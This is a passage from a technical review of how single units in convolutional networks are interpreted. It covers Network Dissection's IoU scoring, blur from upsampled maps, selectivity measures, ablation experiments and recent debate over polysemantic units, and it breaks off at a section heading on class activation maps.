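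These two explanations are compatible. If a unit prefers buses but also responds weakly to many other things, its top images show a real preference but exaggerate it. Both explanations have direct evidence, whereas the only evidence for blur is that coarse maps are less precise.

### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would be to show the same units and images to two groups of annotators, one with coarse maps and one with fine maps. The annotators would not know how the maps were made or what the researchers expected. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

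- **Coarse and fine versions of one explanation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, traced a class score back through a network and could stop at a chosen layer, spreading the remaining score evenly over the pixels below. They concluded that fine maps show local cues and coarse ones the general focus of attention, but they judged the pictures themselves.
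- **Units with and without a cue to position.** Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two covered patches would reduce a unit's response less. Accuracy was 66% to 67% whether people saw the unit's top images whole or with everything blurred except the most important patch, and 60% with no top images. The patches were 90 pixels wide, and nobody named the units.
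- **Coarse and fine maps of class decisions.** Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps help people learn to predict a classifier's answers. When the classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, people ended up 84% accurate with Grad-CAM, 78% with a finer gradient map and 63% with no map. For leaves, where the useful details were small, the figures were 82%, 86% and 79%. The best resolution may thus depend on the size of the cue, but the methods differ in more than resolution.
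- **Names from a single display.** For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people per unit described the highlighted regions in its top images. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had five people group and name activation maps. Neither compared coarse maps with fine ones.

The choice of fine map matters, because a sharp map can mislead too. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used detailed saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on an image or on its caption, and were right only 52% of the time. Deconvolution would be a poor choice for the new experiment, since it can produce outlines that suggest a name by themselves. Measuring the unit's response while covering small patches would be safer. Researchers could then blur the resulting map to make the coarse version, so that the two differ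 only in resolution, and limit both to the same area so that neither group sees more of the photograph.

Each person should see a unit in only one version and be free to answer "no common theme". Adding images from the unit's whole range of responses would test the effect of selecting top images at the same time. The explanations predict different results:

| Main source of the names | Coarse against fine maps | Images from the whole range |
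|---|---|---|
| Blur | Names differ, with fewer parts on fine maps | Names from fine maps fit better |
| Selection of top images | Names mostly agree | Names often fail |
| Real selectivity | Names mostly agree | Names still fit |

A mixed result is quite possible. If people said "head" with coarse maps and "muzzle" with fine ones, and both names remained accurate across the whole range, the unit would be selective, and blur would have changed only the apparent size of what it detects.

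## Network Dissection: scoring a unit by its upsampled map

In 2017, *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, introduced a program that compares a unit's upsampled map with labelled pixels. The program scores how well the map outlines each of 1,197 concepts and names the unit after the best match. Blur might mislead a person who names a unit by looking at its overlays. Using a program removes that risk, although blur still affects the score. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had used a regressor to move and resize each detection, whereas Network Dissection scores the map without adjusting its position or size.

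### From activations to a score

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections, including PASCAL-Part. Broden covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

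For each unit, the procedure is:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Take the cells of all these maps together and find the threshold *T* that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, with each cell anchored at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches *T*. They form the unit's mask, *M*.
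5. For each concept, compare *M* with the set *L* of pixels that have that label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) for the whole dataset.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The score for a unit and a concept is

IoU = (sum over images of |*M* ∩ *L*|) / (sum over images of |*M* ∪ *L*|),

where the bars mean "number of pixels in". The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, so a unit for legs loses nothing on images that nobody labelled for parts. Within those images, every missed leg and every false alarm lowers the score.

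### How low the bar is

Suppose a part measures 10 by 10 pixels and the unit's mask is a 48-by-48-pixel square around it, as wide as three cells at AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The part lies entirely inside the mask, so the IoU is 100/2,304, or 0.043. If this happened in every image, the unit would count as a detector of the part, although 96% of its mask lies outside the part. A unit whose mask exactly covered one instance in twenty and nothing else would also pass, with an IoU of 0.05.

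Most units make both kinds of error. If *p* is the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and *r* the share of the concept's pixels that the mask covers, then

IoU = 1 / (1/*p* + 1/*r* − 1).

When *p* and *r* are both 1/13, or about 8%, the IoU is exactly 0.04.

The IoU threshold is still well above chance. A mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of at most about 0.005 with any concept, an eighth of the 0.04 required to count as a detector. A unit that meets the threshold is therefore very probably associated with the concept, or with something that tends to appear beside it.

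The best units score well above the threshold. In a ResNet-152 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found a train unit with an IoU of 0.293 and a dog unit with 0.216. If the train unit's mask wrongly included as much area as it missed, 45% of the mask would lie on trains and it would cover 45% of their area. The few scores they list for parts are lower. Three AlexNets trained without human labels, by matching images to sounds, solving jigsaw puzzles or colouring in grey photographs, each had a unit for heads, with IoUs between 0.056 and 0.091.

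The typical unit scores closer to the IoU threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied Network Dissection to the last layer of a ResNet-18 and found an average IoU of 0.05. On average, 14% of the area a unit marked had the unit's label, and the unit marked 15% of all the area with that label.

Bau and colleagues reply that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That justifies using the threshold to compare networks, but not calling a unit with an IoU of 0.05 a wheel detector in the sense used here.

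### What the threshold does to the blur

Applying a high threshold to the map removes much of the spread that interpolation adds. At AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, interpolation spreads an isolated active cell over 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total). If the cell's value is twice the threshold, about 157 of those pixels remain above it. If the value is a quarter above the threshold, about 22 remain. The size of the mask around an isolated cell therefore depends on how strongly the unit responds, not on the size of what it responds to.

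The coarse grid limits the score for small parts even when the unit works perfectly. Take a part 10 pixels wide and a unit whose active cells always reach twice the threshold:

| Position of the part | Cells that respond | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Directly under a cell's centre | That cell | 0.63 |
| Midway between four cells | All four | 0.11 |
| Midway between four cells | One of the four | 0.02 |

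The unit has found the part in all three cases, but in the last one it scores below the bar.

Fixing the share at 0.5% also favours concepts that cover about that share of the pixels. Suppose the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for scoring. If sky fills 10% of those pixels, even a perfect sky unit can mark only a twentieth of the sky, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.05. If a part fills only 0.01%, the mask is fifty times as large as the part, and the IoU cannot exceed 0.02. A low score for a rare, small part is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a detector for it.

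### What people made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using an AlexNet trained on scenes. They started from phrases that people had written for its units in the 2015 survey of scene and object networks. Raters accepted such a phrase for 194 of the 256 units at the fifth convolutional layer. For each of these units, raters then saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and some from the program, and the raters did not know which. The journal version of the paper, by Zhou and colleagues, breaks the results down by type:

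| What the unit responds to, according to people | Units | Human phrase accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Only 16 units, or 6% of the layer, responded to parts, and raters accepted the automatic label for 12 of them. That 6% is close to the 7% that annotators found in the PASCAL-Part study. The 71% agreement applies only to units that people could already interpret, so raters accepted an automatic label for about 138 of the layer's 256 units. The raters also saw only the strongest responses.

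Larger networks have more detectors, but many of them duplicate one another. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layers of two networks:

| Network | Trained on | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Objects | 256 | 49 | 21 |
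| AlexNet | Scenes | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | Objects | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Scenes | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts its units match. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units raised this number, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 made little difference.

### Rotating the layer

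At each position, AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer outputs 256 numbers, one per unit, which define a point in a space with 256 axes. Concepts may lie along most directions in this space, in which case any mixture of units would look as meaningful as a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues had argued for this view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Alternatively, training may line concepts up with the axes, in which case single units would look more meaningful than mixtures.

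To find out, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random and ran Network Dissection on the result. With only two units, *a* and *b*, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

new unit 1 = 0.71*a* + 0.71*b*

new unit 2 = 0.71*b* − 0.71*a*.

If *a* responds to wheels and *b* to grass, new unit 1 responds to both. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers *a* and *b*. A network that undoes the rotation in its next layer therefore produces the same outputs as before.

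Fully rotating the layer's responses reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network on the rotated responses. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, so the rotated layer was almost as useful for the task as the original.

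This is good evidence that single units are more interpretable than random mixtures. If the matches came only from Broden's large vocabulary or the low IoU threshold, random mixtures would have matched about as many concepts. The experiment also gives a reason to prefer scores over visual inspection. For heads, one mixture's top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's.

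The 80% drop does not show how precise the original units were, because a detector leaves the count whether its IoU falls from 0.05 to 0.03 or from 0.3 to zero. The comparison also favors single units, since each new unit mixes all 256 old ones with a typical weight of only 1/16, so no original unit dominates. A carefully chosen mixture might match a part better than any single unit, as some of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' groups of units did.

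Training also seems to affect how well concepts line up with units. Adding batch normalization, which rescales a layer's responses during training, left an AlexNet's accuracy about the same but greatly reduced its number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. It can't be decisive, since ResNets also use batch normalization and had the most detectors. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe interpretable units as "just a hint" that networks are not completely opaque.

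Researchers still debate whether single units are a natural way to divide up a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in language models describe the models' computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. This supports studying single units, but the evidence is about text models and does not measure how precisely a unit detects anything.

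### The choice of vocabulary

Network Dissection can only give a unit a name that Broden contains. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a unit that detects the corner of a room, and that a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools might score too low to count as a "chair" detector. The program and people can also describe the same images differently. It labelled one unit "chequered", a texture, where people had written "windows".

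One reply is to let users choose the words. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced human outlines with those of a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match any word a user supplies. Their labels are formulas of up to three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". With the same list of words, the average IoU for the strongest activations of a scene-trained ResNet-18 was 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Users can also add missing words. For example, one unit seemed to respond to shops, which were not on the list, and its IoU rose when La Rosa and Gilpin added them.

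But the labels still depend on how the outlines are drawn. For the strongest activations, the two versions agreed on only 56% of the labels. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", while in other cases neither set of labels included a word for the pattern that the images shared. There are also too many formulas to try them all, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons (2025)* points out that the usual search may miss the best one. Network Dissection avoids this problem by trying every concept individually.

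A high IoU can also be misleading if the test images are unlike those the network learned from. La Rosa and Gilpin took a network trained only on birds and tested it on photographs of everyday scenes. Its units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. The pool table score is higher than that of Bau and colleagues' best unit for "train", although the two studies thresholded the activations differently. The bird network had no reason to learn about pool tables, so the unit may respond to something like a flat green surface, which in those photographs happened to be a pool table.

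### Weaker activations

The strict threshold excludes 99.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou and colleagues varied the share they kept from 0.25% to 4%. As this share grew, more units matched colours and textures. One unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses were then both labelled detectors of the colour brown. They defend the strict threshold because it reveals these finer differences between units. This is a fair reason to use it for naming what a unit responds to *most*, but a unit that also responds to brown things in general is not strictly a horse detector.

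To study weaker responses, La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. In a ResNet-18, 93% of the labels for the lowest range were of a kind that untrained networks also produce, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The share fell to 37% in the second-lowest range and to 1% or less in the top three. Ignoring the weakest activations therefore loses little, which partly answers the criticism of Network Dissection.

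Earlier work had found that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts at their strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues included weaker activations too, using five ranges in all, and put the share at about 85%. They judged 128 units by hand and warn that such judgements are subjective. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

Researchers have observed that weaker activations tend to cover the area around whatever the strongest ones mark. Interpolation probably explains part of this, because it adds intermediate values around every peak, and these fall into the lower activation ranges. Labelling each cell of the original map by its activation range before upsampling would show how much of the pattern comes from the unit.

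### Testing labels on all activations

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used two simple checks to compare 18 scores for judging a unit's label. They started from a correct set of labels and randomly removed half of them, or randomly added as many wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. IoU passed, as did the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. The share of top-activating images that show the concept failed completely when they added wrong labels, because labels on other images do not affect it.

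Their example is a unit that responds to cats and dogs but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "pet" has an IoU of 1 for this unit, while "animal" has an IoU of only 0.5. "Animal" would still score perfectly if only the unit's top images were checked, because they all show animals. Network Dissection's own score meets this standard, but the test with human raters fails it because it used only the most active regions.

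The researchers also tested each metric on units with a known function, such as those that output class scores, by measuring how well it ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for the share of top images. They suggest that IoU loses information when it reduces activations to yes or no.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, applied correlation to labels from several automatic methods. If *a* is a unit's activation for an image and *c* the probability that the image shows the concept, the correlation is the average over all images of

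(*a* − mean of *a*)/(standard deviation of *a*) × (*c* − mean of *c*)/(standard deviation of *c*).

It is 1 if the label predicts the activations perfectly and 0 if it is useless as a linear predictor. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, judging which images show each concept, the averages were:

| How the method chooses a single label | Correlation |
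|---|---|
| Overlap with Broden concepts (Network Dissection) | 0.124 |
| Descriptions by language models, mainly of top images (three methods) | 0.092 to 0.153 |
| Match with class names (INVERT) | 0.187 |
| Match with an image-and-text model (CLIP-Dissect) | 0.190 |
| Fit to the whole range of activations (Linear Explanations, using SigLIP) | 0.241 |

The best method used the same SigLIP model as the test, which could have favoured it. But it also came first when people judged the images for 100 units, with a correlation of 0.178 against 0.158 for the next best method. The human study did not include Network Dissection. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Broden lacks the animal species that such a network distinguishes, and that Network Dissection might do better on a scene network.

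Even the winner's correlation, 0.24, is low, since it means that the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation. Allowing a weighted sum of several concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", raised the correlation to 0.29 with class labels but made the description harder to read. Current methods cannot find a short label that explains most of what these units do.

Newer methods don't always use scores that pass the two checks. *LINE (2026)* has a language model propose concepts over repeated rounds and can rank them by the unit's mean activation for each. The mean alone cannot show that a label is too narrow. If a unit responds equally to all cats, "black cat" scores as well as "cat".

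These correlation tests and LINE also reduce each map to one number per image, so they test what activates a unit but not where in the image it activates. La Rosa and Gilpin's method keeps both position and a wide range of activations. Its average IoU for the strongest activations is 0.079, which is the IoU of a mask that has about 15% of its area on the concept and covers about 15% of the concept.

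## Single units tested by selectivity, grouping and removal

Scores such as IoU depend on the shape of a unit's map, so they are affected by blur and coarse grids. Several groups of researchers avoided this problem by ignoring where in the image a unit responds. Some reduced each map to one number per image and looked at which images produced high numbers. Others combined units, or removed them and measured what the network could no longer do. In these experiments, single units were usually poor detectors of object classes, but many were important to the network's performance.

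### How perfect top images can mislead

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show a wheel, and that a unit responds to the photographs at four levels:

| Activation | Photographs with a wheel | Photographs without a wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 150 |
| 20 | 25 | 1,300 |
| 0 | 15 | 8,450 |

The unit responds to 1,535 photographs, and 94% of them have no wheel. Its ten top images all show wheels, so anyone who looked only at those would call it a wheel detector. Counting only activations of 60 or more leaves 60 hits and 150 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 90 removes the false alarms but misses 90 of the 100 wheels.

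Measures of selectivity disagree widely about such a unit:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of top images | Share of the top images that show the thing | 100% |
| Selectivity index | (Mean activation with the thing − mean without) / (sum of the two means) | 0.85 |
| Recall with perfect precision | Share of instances that activate the unit more than any other image does | 10% |
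| Maximum informedness | Share of instances above a threshold minus share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.70 |
| False alarms | Share of the images above that threshold that do not show the thing | 94% |

The selectivity index is high because it averages the 1,450 false alarms with 8,450 zeros.

Gale, Martin and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They recorded 233 units at convolution 5 and about 5,000 in the two fully connected layers that follow, where a unit outputs one number per image and has no map. They looked for the ImageNet class to which each unit was most selective.

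Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Monarchs appear in 59 of its 60 top images, and its selectivity index of 0.92 means that its average response to monarchs is 24 times its average response to everything else. But those 59 photographs are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs do not activate the unit at all. Its maximum informedness is 0.82, and at that threshold Gale and colleagues put the share of false alarms above 99%. (Their other figures imply slightly less, at most 98.7%.)

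No unit did well on the stricter measures. The highest recall at perfect precision was 8%, for another unit that preferred monarchs. By contrast, 1,487 of the 2,239 units recorded in the second fully connected layer had a selectivity index above 0.9. An index that high is easy to reach with 1,000 classes, since a unit that responded equally to 50 of them and to nothing else would have an index of 0.91.

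Even a highly selective unit can have a high false alarm figure, for two reasons. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs, so a unit that responded to every monarch and to 1% of the other images would still have 85% false alarms. The test also counts responses to any other class as false alarms, so a perfect wheel detector that responded equally to 50 kinds of vehicle would have 98% false alarms for any one of them, about the same as unit 1199. The results are therefore strong evidence against calling these units detectors of ImageNet classes, but they leave open whether some of them detect parts. Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

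They also concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable requires some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. This is close to the definition of a part detector used here, and the invented wheel unit fails it at every threshold.

### What people can name and predict

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximisation, in which a program generates artificial images that activate a unit strongly. Five or six people looked at 100 such images for each unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At convolution 5, at least 80% of viewers said yes for only 11 of 256 units (4.3%). In the output layer, where training assigns each unit a class, at least 80% said yes for 59% of units. The instructions told people to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture,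 so a unit that clearly responded to a texture would count as a failure.

Even the units that people could name did not always respond most strongly to what the name suggested. Viewers agreed that the images for unit 183 at convolution 5 showed dogs. The photograph that activated the unit most was of a dog, a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

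People do much better when they only have to predict which of two new photographs will activate a unit more. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants were right 92% of the time after seeing the natural images that activated the unit most, ten points more than with artificial images. However, the new photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's activation range, where prediction is easiest.

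The invented wheel unit shows that predictions can be highly accurate even when a unit has many false alarms. Someone who believed that the unit detects wheels, and guessed when both photographs or neither had one, would be right more than 99% of the time when choosing between photographs with activations of 90 and 0. With activations of 60 and 20, they would be right about 62% of the time, because most photographs at both levels have no wheel. The prediction studies are therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to little besides the part it is said to detect.

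### Concepts spread over several units

Several units together might detect a part even if no single unit does so reliably. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) ranked units by their selectivity for a class and found the smallest number that reached a given accuracy. For a few classes, such as people, very few units were enough to reach most of that accuracy. Most classes needed many more, which suggests a distributed code.

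In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang and colleagues treated the responses of all units at one position as a single pattern. They collected these patterns from many photographs and grouped similar ones into clusters. Each cluster's centre served as a part detector, which responds wherever the pattern in a new photograph is close to that centre. A cluster can detect a wheel from a combination of moderate responses, none of which would stand out in a single unit's map. Using whole patterns reduced the ambiguity, but some clusters still matched several parts that look alike.

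Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from labelled concepts instead. For each concept they learned one weight per unit, so that the weighted sum

*w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ × *a*ₙ

is high at positions that show the concept and low elsewhere, where each *a* is a unit's response at that position. For example, suppose that one unit responds to pointed shapes and another to fur. The first is active on a cat's ear and on the tip of a leaf, the second on the ear and on the cat's back. If each response is 1 and both weights are 1, the sum is 2 on the ear and 1 on the leaf and the back. A threshold of 1.5 then isolates the ear, although neither unit detects ears. The pooled groups in the PASCAL-Part test could not do this.

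Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts need several units and that one unit often helps encode several concepts. For objects, they recommend only 16 units per concept, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes a version of Net2Vec with that limit.

Some of the weighted sum's advantage over single units comes from the method, because the sum equals the best single unit when every other unit has a weight of zero. It should therefore never do worse on the images used for fitting. Its success on new images shows that the layer contains the information, but a classifier can also use information that the network does not use.

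### Removing units

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated units to see which ones a network depends on, and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity index for classes. They used three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

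Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, too, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

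Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which depend heavily on single units tend to generalise badly. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As they removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and true labels, the five that did best on new photographs also withstood the loss of units better than the five worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that analysing highly selective units may be misleading.

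They note that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not hold for units selective for features such as wheels. They also averaged the damage over all classes, which prompted a reply from some of the researchers behind Network Dissection.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a convolution 5 unit whose top images showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops come to about 0.1 points, roughly half the overall loss. Overall accuracy can therefore hide a large effect on a few classes.

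The bed unit was not exceptional. Zhou and colleagues found that, for more than half of the units in its layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes makes the losses look larger, but chance alone would also produce gains of about the same size, and the gains were slight.

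In both papers, removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units. In the scene network, however, removing selective units caused a larger drop in the class that was worst affected. Removing units with a high IoU in Network Dissection also caused a larger drop in one class, though the link was weaker, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" or "wheel" helps with several classes. One unit in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet had wheels in its top images, and wheels are an important part of the three classes that lost the most accuracy when it was removed. This links the unit's apparent selectivity for wheels to the network's decisions. But the unit could have this effect while also responding to plates and coins, so it might still be a poor wheel detector.

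Removing several units has a larger effect than removing one. When Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing units at random had a negligible effect.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran a related experiment on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG16. They tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from an equal number of other scenes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

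| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy across all scenes by less than one point. These units are therefore necessary and almost sufficient for recognising ski resorts. This agrees with the PASCAL-Part ablations, in which about 9 of 256 units clearly mattered for each class. A class depends on a small set of units, rather than on one dedicated detector or the whole layer equally.

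If two units both respond to beds, ablating either one may do little harm because the other still responds, so both will look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), argue that such redundancy may explain why ablation studies conflict. They add that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether learning selective units was necessary.

Researchers tested whether networks need class-selective units by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, but increasing it severely harmed performance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing selective units hurts a network more in the first rounds of training than later. Networks therefore use the selective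 units that ordinary training gives them, but can learn to do the same task with much less selective ones. Since these experiments controlled selectivity for classes, they do not show whether a network could manage without units selective for parts.

### A car unit built from windows and wheels

The strongest case for meaningful units comes from examining the weights that connect them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They traced a unit that responds to cars back to three units in the previous layer, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels.

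The positions of the weights matter as much as their size. The car unit's weights for windows are positive in the upper part of its filter and negative in the lower part. For wheels it is the other way round. With invented numbers, the arrangement looks like this:

| Input | Weight in the upper half | Weight in the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Window unit | +3 | −2 |
| Wheel unit | −2 | +3 |

If each input unit has a response of 1, an upright car gives 3 + 3 = 6. A wheel alone at the bottom gives 3, and an upside-down car gives −2 − 2 = −4.

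Examining the car unit's weights is a more demanding test than looking at the wheel unit's top images. If wheels appeared in those images only by accident, we would not expect the car unit to weight the wheel unit positively specifically where a car's wheels are. The weights also show how the network uses the wheel unit's response, which a label or an IoU score does not.

But the circuit would work almost as well if the wheel unit responded to any dark disc. Few things other than cars have dark discs below and windows above, so the car unit can be fairly selective even when its inputs are not. The circuit is therefore good evidence that the wheel unit's response to wheels has a function, but much weaker evidence that the unit responds only to wheels. It is also only one example, though a carefully studied one, so we can't infer from it how many units are similar.

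*Zoom In* also reported polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over units that mainly respond to dogs. Another unit, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The researchers explained such units by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores several unrelated concepts in each unit.

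### New readings of the same units

Cammarata, one of the researchers who found the car circuit, now rejects that explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, he argues that no later unit uses the supposed combination of car and dog responses, so there is no reason to think the network stored a car there. He knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

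He also interprets unit 4e:55 differently, as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases support this reading because an explanation devised afterwards only to link cats and cars would not predict them. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

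Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the original network, but he judged 99 to 100% of those in the new one easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. Small versions had, for example, one unit for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. If this is right, deep layers looked muddled to earlier researchers partly because of old architectures and weak tools.

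An interpretable unit need not detect a part, however. A V-shape unit has one clear theme but would detect cat faces poorly, since it misses round faces and responds to pool tables. It resembles the unit in the PASCAL-Part study that matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes themes even further from parts in CLIP, a system trained to match images with text. Most units in one of CLIP's convolutional networks were easy to interpret, including one that responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Both kinds of unit would fail tests against a fixed list of parts.

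Researchers also disagree about how loosely a theme may be defined. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. The objection has merit, because "pointed shapes" covers many images. In a fair test, people would use the new description to predict the unit's response over its whole range, including its response to images that neither side had chosen.

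Most of the current work on single units, usually called neurons, concerns language models. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in one such model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job when he counts positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of another model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 models and reports that larger ones need more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their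 total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

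## Class activation maps and the pixels behind a map cell

The label a network gives a photograph depends on hundreds of units, so knowing what single units respond to does not explain why the network chose it. A class activation map (CAM) is the sum of the maps of all units in the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its effect on a class score. In some networks, the CAM splits the score exactly among its cells. Researchers enlarge the CAM to cover the photograph, but the pixels beneath a bright cell may not be the ones that made it bright.

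### Splitting a class score among cells

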